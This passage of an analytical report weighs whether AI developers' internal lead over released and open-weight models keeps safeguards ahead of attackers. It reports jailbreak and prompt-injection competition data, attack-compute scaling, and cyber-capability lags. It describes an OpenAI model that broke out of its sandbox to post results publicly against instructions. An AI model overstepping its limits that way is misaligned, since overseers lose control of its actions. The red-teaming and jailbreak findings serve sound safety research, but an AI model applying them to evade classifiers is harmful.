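Finally, the targets lacked the kind of classifiers that now protect leading products, and persuasion may be of little use against such classifiers. In February 2026, UK AISI reported that an automated attack could produce universal jailbreaks against the strongest deployed classifiers. UK AISI presents the attack as a new technique, which suggests that it did not depend on a superior model. If so, outsiders could break classifiers without first matching the capability of developers' internal models.

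### Capability and resistance to attack

Panfilov and colleagues found that more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. If that always held, developers could expect safeguards to improve as a side effect of building better models. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, instead attributes the improvements his team at AISI saw to developers' investment in classifiers and safety training, though the team had still jailbroken every model it had tried. Within a single model, where capability was constant, the team took about thirty times as long to break the safeguards on biological misuse as those on other harmful requests. The developer had put most of its protective effort into biological misuse.

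Davies also showed a plot comparing each model's robustness in a public attack competition with its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The summary published with the talk gives an R² of 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

Dziemian and colleagues, who include Davies, report almost the same figure, probably from the same data, so the two should count as one finding. In their competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. The correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31 (R² = 0.096). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar GPQA scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%.

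With only 13 models, however, this is weak evidence that capability has no effect. A standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are compatible with a strong protective effect or a slightly harmful one. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were also more resistant. Capability could explain this, or Anthropic may have trained the larger models more thoroughly.

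*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports similar results from an earlier competition that tested more models, 22 in total, with 1.8 million attack attempts. GPT-4.5 was far larger than GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but was not correspondingly harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different levels of resistance to attack.

These results conflict less with the capability-gap curve than they seem to. Panfilov and colleagues included models that could barely answer exam questions, while the competition of 13 models compared products that were all fairly capable. A relationship that is clear across a wide range can disappear within a narrow part of it. The success rates also measure different things, because Panfilov and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 25 attempts worked, whereas Dziemian and colleagues divided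 successes by all attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) advises researchers to record such limits on attempts separately and to give the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack, because some requests succeed without any attack.

Davies's finding undermines the hope that models will become secure by becoming smarter. But all the attackers in the competitions were people, and only the targets varied in capability, so the competitions provide little evidence about how much a developer gains by attacking with a stronger model.

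### Finding more attacks and finding the same ones

The argument for staying ahead depends on the developer finding the attacks that outsiders would find. Panfilov and colleagues measured how often each attacker succeeded, which does not show whether the stronger attackers found everything the weaker ones did. Their comparison of methods gives some reason to doubt that they did. PAP was the least effective method overall but did relatively well against the better-protected targets, so a developer that used only the method with the best average would have missed some of what PAP found.

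*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that this can happen even within one method. The study tested two kinds of jailbreak attack, each with many settings. For both, the setting with the highest success rate missed requests that other settings could unblock. A developer that repairs only the weaknesses its best setting finds will leave others open, and an outsider with a weaker model may happen to choose a setting that finds them. Developers can partly address this by running many varied attackers, which depends more on effort than on having the best model.

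Evidence about transfer, in which an attack developed on one model is tried on another, is more encouraging for developers. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a sample of successful attacks from their competition against every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that attacks on robust models transferred better.

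CyberScoop's podcast described jailbreaks moving from small open-weight models to frontier systems. The replay results suggest that such transfer is uncommon when the frontier system is well defended, at least for prompt injection. An attacker who practises on a weakly protected model mostly learns attacks that a strongly protected one resists. To find better attacks, outsiders need access to the strong target, which they normally get only on release day, while the developer can practise on it for months beforehand. This early access would give the developer an advantage even if both sides had the same attacking model.

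However, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* also found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, so outsiders can prepare for a new release by attacking the same company's previous one.

### Attack compute and defence compute

Attackers and defenders can also improve their results by using more computing power. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Most of the targets were language models trained for simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacker added a short string of text to the input to make the model give the wrong answer, and the defender used repeated rounds of adversarial training.

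The horizontal axis of the paper's main chart shows the computing power used for adversarial training. The vertical axis shows the computing power an attacker needs per example to succeed 2% of the time. Both are shares of the computing power used to train the original model, and both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples. Each model size has its own line.

A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its spending, the attacker must double its own to keep succeeding 2% of the time. All the measured slopes were below 1, so the attacker could maintain that rate by spending less than twice as much. With a hypothetical slope of 0.5, the attacker would only have to double its spending when the defender quadrupled its own. If both sides keep doubling their budgets, attacks on a model of fixed size succeed more often.

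The slope describes how compute requirements grow, but doesn't directly measure which side uses more compute in total. The defender trains once, while the attacker in this experiment needs more compute for every input. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the original training compute succeeded half the time against a model without adversarial training. After adversarial training that used only ten times as much compute as one such attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. An attacker who wants to fool the filter on thousands of emails would therefore need much more compute than the defender used for adversarial training. A universal jailbreak changes this comparison because the attacker can run the search once and reuse the result.

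When defenders used the same share of computing power, attackers also needed a larger share against larger models. If that trend continues, attacking sufficiently large models could eventually take more computing power than defending them. Without adversarial training, however, larger models were more robust on some tasks, no better on others and occasionally worse. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the computing power they need, also found that the benefits of size varied with the type of attack. It compared Qwen models of up to seven billion parameters, so its results may not carry over to frontier models.

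Howe and colleagues also tested what a defender gains from training against a strong attack. Training against an attack that used direct access to the model's internals made models of all sizes more resistant to a weaker attack without that access. Training against random strings gave small models limited protection against the strong attack and large models even less. These results support developers' use of the strongest attacker they have. But none of the models reliably kept its protection when the researchers moved the hostile text from the end of the input to the beginning, so training against a stronger attacker may not help against a different kind of attack.

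The classifiers in this experiment were much simpler than a modern chatbot, and the strongest attacks needed a kind of access that outsiders don't have to closed models. The researchers also left out the input and output filters that developers place around their products. The exact slopes are therefore weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. The finding that attack success rises smoothly with spending is more likely to apply to those models, because it held across the models, sizes and attacks the researchers tried.

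### What a lead of a few months buys

Suppose that a few months of progress raise the best available attacker's MMLU-Pro score from 0.80 to 0.85. These numbers are only illustrative, because that test can't measure today's leads. Against a target that scores 0.85, the median line predicts that the success rate will rise from 54% to 67%, or by about six of the 50 requests. Against a much better defended target, where attacks seldom work, the same improvement would multiply the success rate by about 1.7. If attempts were independent, an outsider with the older model could make up for this with about 70% more attempts. Repeated attempts usually bring diminishing returns, so the outsider would need more than that, but a few months' lead in attacking skill still looks modest.

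The developer may gain more from the months of lead time than from the stronger attacking model, because it can use them to train its defences. In the equation for the capability-gap curve, a better attacking model changes the gap, while safety training mainly lowers *b*. The gap shrinks as outsiders get better models, but the benefit of the training remains. On the median line, lowering *b* by 1.5 would offset an improvement in outsiders' models from 0.70 to about 0.86. The difference in *b* between Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 was nearly four times as large, so a reduction of 1.5 is possible. But neither figure measures how much training a developer can do in a few months without making the product refuse too many legitimate requests.

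Computing power does not depend on having a lead, and wealthy outsiders can buy it too. But before release, the developer can use it to attack the product while nobody outside can. After release, attempts by many separate people add up. In the competition of 13 models, successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts, and participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to find. A developer that attacks its product only before launch would therefore fall behind even if outsiders never got a better model.

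## How far internal models run ahead of released ones

The internal lead is hard to measure because companies announce release dates but seldom say when their staff began using a model. The few cases from 2026 with usable dates suggest a lead of about one to four months. There is much less evidence that developers use the stronger model to attack safeguards during that time.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

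The clearest dates are for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, its best public model at the time. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

The public learned of Mythos Preview on 26 March, when Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft announcement in a publicly searchable data store. According to the draft, training was complete. Anthropic confirmed that some early-access customers were already testing the model. On 7 April it announced that it would give Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive security work, and on 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone. The selected organisations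 could move to Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger.

Anthropic's staff therefore had sole access to the model for at most 30 days. The selected organisations got it after six weeks, and the public got an equally capable model after 15 weeks. Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 led on nearly all the benchmarks it had tested, so rivals had apparently not released a model as capable before then.

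The 15 weeks may slightly overstate the lead, because the February version was an early one that Anthropic may have improved before April. For hacking, 15 weeks may be too short, because Fable 5 passes hacking requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The public got the model on 9 June, but could use its full hacking ability only by breaking its safeguards.

The model was also much stronger than its predecessor. Anthropic found that the model could independently discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz judged the jump from Opus 4.6 to be equal to several ordinary releases.

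Anthropic spent part of the 15 weeks building the classifiers that made a general release possible. It could also test the classifiers with the model itself before outsiders had access to it, although its automated test of Fable 5 used the older Opus 4.7 as the attacker.

Outsiders can sometimes reach an unreleased model too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could access Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic discovered the incident through a tip in April 2026 and closed the gap the same day, and nobody took the weights.

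### Model 2

In its risk report of 14 August 2026, which covers the period up to 15 July, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic considers it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. Anthropic's staff still used the model heavily.

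Anthropic has said only that Model 2 was among the models it had by 15 July, five weeks after it released Fable 5, its best public model. Within five weeks of that release, then, Anthropic again had a stronger model than any it had made public. This gave it the newer model it needed to stay ahead of attackers who got help from Fable 5.

It is harder to establish when a public model matched Model 2. Anthropic's risk report puts Model 2 about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the Anthropic ECI (AECI). The AECI is the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic published AECI scores for its newer models on 1 September. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so the Mythos 5.1 score measures the underlying ability of both.

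| Model | Date | AECI score | Points above Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 159.46 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 24 July | 160.73 | 1.27 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 161.98 | 2.52 |

On these figures, Opus 5 almost matched Model 2, and Fable 5.1 overtook it by about a point. But the evidence is weak. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models, so gaps from August and September are not strictly comparable. The 95% intervals for Mythos 5.1 (158.20 to 169.00) and Mythos 5 (156.30 to 165.46) also overlap heavily. When Anthropic introduced Opus 5 in July, it described the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet the September index puts Opus 5 ahead by 1.27 points, so a gap of 1.5 points could be just as unimportant.

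Model 2 stood out on CoBench, Anthropic's test of internal research work. The model being tested gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mowshowitz reports scores of 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2. On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5, but this doesn't show whether Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5 reached Model 2's level.

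Fable 5.1 therefore probably overtook Model 2 in general ability on 1 September, but perhaps not at the work Anthropic most wanted Model 2 for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, with improvements in coding and reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers it moderately more capable than its predecessor. By then, a public model had very likely overtaken Model 2. Counting from 15 July, the lead was about seven weeks if Fable 5.1 was the first to catch up, or about 17 weeks if Fable 5.2 was. Any time Anthropic had been using Model 2 before 15 July would add to the lead.

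Neither the AECI nor CoBench measures skill at breaking safeguards. A model that is unusually good at finding faults in Anthropic's code may be no better than Mythos 5 at getting another model to misbehave.

### What 1.5 points are worth in time

The 1.5 points can also be converted into months of progress, which measures how much stronger Model 2 was and not how long it stayed unreleased. The conversion has to use the AECI's own pace, because Anthropic calculates the index from internal test results and its scores are not comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic fixes the score of Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, at 130. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 a little over 26 months later:

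(161.98 − 130) / 26 ≈ 1.2 points per month

1.5 / 1.2 ≈ 1.2 months

Model 2 was about five weeks ahead of Mythos 5 at the average pace of progress. Mowshowitz estimated the lead at about a month but suspected this was too low, because Anthropic may not have given an internal model the general skills that the index measures.

The pace has probably not been constant. METR, an organisation that tests AI models and their developers' claims, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate, which is that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If the pace doubled then, the 32 points work out at about 0.85 a month before October 2025 and 1.7 a month since. At the faster rate, 1.5 points take just under four weeks.

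The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) estimates the new pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. In September, Anthropic instead regarded Mythos Preview as a one-time jump, after which progress continued at the old rate. If so, the average of 1.2 points a month overstates ordinary progress because it includes the jump, so Model 2 was more than five weeks ahead.

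### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had the model by about 20 May, when it announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. On 20 July, only some of OpenAI's own staff had access to it. The lead was therefore at least two months, assuming that OpenAI had not released an equally capable model in the meantime.

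OpenAI did not say when staff first used the model, and it did not link the model to a later product. If the first public model to match it was GPT-6 Astra, which went on sale on 3 September, the lead was at least three and a half months.

Staff had no access to the model for part of that time. It was much more persistent than earlier models and kept looking for ways around restrictions. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had stopped when they met the same restriction. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole series of actions instead of judging each one separately. It restored limited access several weeks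 before it published the account.

This is good evidence that a stronger model can find weaknesses that weaker ones miss, which is the second premise of the argument for staying ahead. It also shows that a lead is less useful if the developer can't control the model well enough to run it. But the weaknesses were in the restrictions on OpenAI's own agents, not in safeguards against hostile customers, and the model found them during ordinary research, without being set to look for them.

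OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with the new protections in place. The protections caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. A developer could improve a product's safeguards the same way, by having such a model attack them and then fixing the weaknesses it finds.

### Pre-release testing by outsiders

Developers also give outside testers access to models before release, so the internal lead is at least as long as that access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the access periods that companies and testers had made public by April 2026. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.1.

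| Model | Release | Tester | Known period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
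| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |

The recent testing periods are much shorter than those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but this does not prove that internal leads have shrunk. Companies disclose only some of the periods, and the testers did different jobs. A testing period can also be much shorter than the real lead. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, while another tester, Apollo Research, received a version of the model 12 days before release. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most such evaluations.

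Most of this work measured what a model could do or whether it would behave badly on its own, not how well its safeguards resisted attack. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests itself and relied largely on benchmark scores and answers from Anthropic. Exceptions include the two weeks of prompt-injection testing before GPT-5's release and UK AISI's attacks on Fable 5. But such outside attacks take up only a small part of a lead that lasts months, so most of the benefit depends on what the developer does itself.

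The release of Mythos 5.1 also gives an estimate of an ordinary lead. METR had ten working days with the model before its release on 1 September, so it existed by mid-August. Its training data runs to June 2026, so Anthropic cannot have finished it before then. The lead was therefore between two weeks and three months.

### Internal models as attackers

GPT-Red is the clearest example of a developer using an internal-only model to attack its own safeguards, though the model's advantage came from special training rather than a newer underlying model. Anthropic says it uses Model 2 for coding, data generation and other agentic work. The generated data could include attacks for training classifiers, but that is a guess.

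Developers have models suitable for attacking their own safeguards. Anthropic made a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 before release, and testers used it to assess how much the model could help with biological weapons. Anthropic could have used the same version to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards. That would have been a demanding test, because the most outsiders could hope for on launch day is the new model's full help in attacking its own protections.

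A company may have good reasons to use an older model as the attacker. Its strongest model is expensive to run and in demand for other work, and OpenAI's experience suggests that it may also need close monitoring. An older model may find most weaknesses, but the developer then gives up the benefit of a stronger attacker.

### Why outsiders cannot measure the lead well

Much of what outsiders know about these models comes from accidents and voluntary disclosures. They learned of Mythos Preview through a misconfigured website and of Model 2 through a report that was already a month out of date. A company can also have many versions of a model at once and improve them continuously, so there may be no single day when it first had a given capability.

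METR has had unusually close access to Anthropic, including performance data on unreleased models, but not unrestricted use of the models themselves. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. The reason is understandable, but the redactions prevent the outsiders who know most about the lead from publishing what they know.

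The law does little to fill the gap. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined the European Union's AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law, as they stood in January 2026. One shortcoming they found is in which models the rules cover. The European code requires detailed reports on a model only when the company puts it on the market. The federal bill would prohibit some releases but has no equivalent penalty for a model that never leaves the company. The California and New York laws cover "extensive" internal use but don't define "extensive".

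Another gap is that the rules are mostly written for a company that finishes a product, assesses it and then releases it. But staff can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools, and the company largely decides which changes are big enough to report.

Regulators also have trouble finding out which internal models exist. California and New York require large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and need not include the underlying test results. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code and weights, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask. New York requires developers to register themselves but not their internal models. A company could comply with all of these rules without telling the public when it first used a model.

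### An estimate of one to four months

The table below shows the lead in each of the four cases. Where the starting date is unknown, the lead runs from the first date the company is known to have had the model.

| Model | In-house by | Public equivalent | Internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 24 February | Fable 5, 9 June | 15 weeks |
| OpenAI's long-running model | About 20 May | Unknown; still restricted on 20 July | At least 2 months |
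| Model 2 | 15 July | Probably Fable 5.1, 1 September; otherwise Fable 5.2, 9 November | At least 7 weeks, or at least 17 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Between June and mid-August | Fable 5.1, 1 September | 2 weeks to 3 months |

A range of one to four months fits all of them. The upper end comes from Mythos Preview and the slower reading of Model 2. The lower end is a judgement based mainly on Mythos 5.1. A lead of two weeks is possible for that model, but Anthropic's staff had used it extensively in their daily work before release, which suggests a longer one.

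Four cases from two companies are a small sample, and three of them became known for unusual reasons. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and never meant to release Model 2, and OpenAI wrote about its long-running model because the model had misbehaved. Mythos 5.1 is the only routine release among them, so ordinary leads may be in the lower half of the range. But two of the four figures are only minimums, and a company could have kept a model internal for much longer than four months without anyone outside knowing.

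## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Once a developer releases a model, the developer's remaining lead over attackers who can use only open-weight models is the open-weight lag. Most recent estimates fall between three and ten months, and much of the spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag. GLM-5.2, for example, was 3.4 to 6.7 months behind, depending on the test. For hacking, the dangerous skill that testers have examined most closely, the evidence suggests a lag of four to seven months.

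### Measuring a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open-weight model that set a record among open-weight models on some test, find the first closed model that scored at least as well, and count the time between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard benchmarks. GLM-5.2, by the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 when it came out on 16 June 2026. The first closed model to reach that level was GPT-5.4, released on 5 March, so the lag was 3.4 months. Of the 324 open-weight models in the data, only 23 set a record, and their lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3.

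This method gives the time since closed models first reached the level that open-weight models have just reached, so it is a poor measure of how far open-weight models are from the best closed model. Claude Fable 5, which scored 60, was eight days old when yaroslavvb collected the data.

The alternative is to count how long each closed model's record goes unmatched. Fable 5's record had then stood for eight days, which is a minimum because the count continues until an open-weight model catches up. A developer would like to know how long its newest model will stay ahead, but nobody can know that until the lead is over. The backward method counts only gaps that have already closed, so if closed models made a leap tomorrow that open-weight models could not match for two years, the most recent backward lag would still be a few months.

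The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 but would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Attackers who want a model without monitoring have to wait until they can download the weights, so measuring the lag to the announcement makes it two weeks too short.

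### Epoch's three and four months

Epoch AI has twice used its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025 it found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, over a period that began in January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, for the first five months of that year, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

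Four months and 8 points do not seem to fit together. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

Epoch likens the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch counts as catching up. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch resamples them many times and recalculates every model's score each time. An open-weight model counts as having caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, even if its best estimate is still lower. The 8 points, however, are the difference between best estimates. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

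The last month or so of the estimate comes from assuming steady progress, but records arrive in jumps, and the pace in any few months can differ from the two-year average.

The 5% rule could halve the estimated lag of Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026 and which has an ECI score of 151.60. The closed record had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.45, so by best estimates Kimi was five months behind. If the rule counts Kimi as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with the next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro at 154.19, but not with the models of 5 February 2026, the lag is only two and a half months. Kimi and GPT-5.2 Pro are less than three points apart, which is well within the uncertainty of the scores.

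Epoch also repeats the comparison for every day of the period, so its average includes the time between open-weight records. If Kimi K2.6 was still the best open-weight model on 28 May, its lag by best estimates had grown from five months to more than six. Methods that use only release days, such as yaroslavvb's, measure each open-weight model's lag at its shortest.

The four-month figure is best read as the low end of the general lag in early 2026, and the central estimate is six or seven months. A developer deciding how soon to expect open-weight models to match a closed one could reasonably plan for four months.

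### Public and private benchmarks

Epoch gives two more reasons why its figure may be too low. The index leaves out closed models that lack enough public results, including some that companies hold back. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published, plausibly because their makers tune them harder for the public ones.

Open-weight models can trail closed ones by much longer on benchmarks with private questions. One comparison used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, set thresholds every few percentage points on each, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each threshold. In 2026, the lag was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones.

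CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows the same pattern in a single model. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that tests advanced models. It gave GLM-5.2 a well-known public test of software repair and a private test, PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

| Model | Public software test | PortBench (private) |
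|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. Z.ai had said its model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench the model did significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. Familiarity with public questions may not explain the whole difference between the two tests, because they also require different skills.

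Private benchmarks also have problems. Some testers keep their questions secret by running open-weight models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the scores, and some of the benchmarks are only partly private. Even so, the longer estimate of the lag may be more relevant to attacks on safeguards. A new product's defences, like private questions, are unfamiliar to the attacking model, and nobody has tuned it on them.

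A benchmark's age can also distort the measured lag. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue against judging all models by one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark belongs to a particular era. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5% on a set of school mathematics competition problems, which leaves almost no room for a gap to show. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

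### The lag in hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or working out what a compiled program does. Of these, 18 were for people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty, which put it four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model from five months earlier.

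AISI also tested the models on simulated company networks. An attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which put it nearly seven months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it loses track of a long plan.

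CAISI reached a similar result for hacking with different tests. It estimates each model's ability from which tasks the model solves and how difficult they are. Gaining 400 points on its scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to 91%. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.6 in hacking, but overall it was only about level with the older GPT-5.2.

The lag for GLM-5.2 therefore depends on the test:

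| Test | Closed model at about the same level | Its release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's hacking benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI's overall measure | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
| AISI's simulated network | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

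Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which is running the attacker's own code on the target. The best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, but the results show that open-weight models in July still lacked a capability that closed models had.

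### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

That changed within weeks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete working attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays the figures. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second test of 100 tasks, the rates were 4% and 6%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had scored zero. The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are so small that they could easily be chance, so the tests do not show that either model is better.

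Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in stressing the dangers of open-weight models. But Japan's AI Safety Institute also found a sharp improvement, rating GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

If Z.ai kept to its schedule, it released the weights of a model that matched Mythos Preview at this task around 28 August. That was 4.7 months after Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview and 2.6 months after it released the equally capable Fable 5 to everyone. Counting from the release to selected organisations is probably fairer, since Fable 5's safeguards kept most of the public from using its hacking ability. The total lead on this skill was six months, counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's own staff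 got Mythos Preview, with 15 weeks of it before Fable 5's public release and 11 and a half after.

Broader tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that it was the best open-weight model on Epoch's hacking index, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but still trailed the leading closed models.

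Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, suggest that GLM-5.3 matches closed models at finding flaws but trails Mythos 5 at building attacks. On a test of finding flaws, it scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are so close that the test may have become too easy to tell such models apart. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Attackers who mainly need to find flaws may therefore have had almost no wait for a comparable open-weight model, while those who need the hardest attacks still did not have one.

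### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

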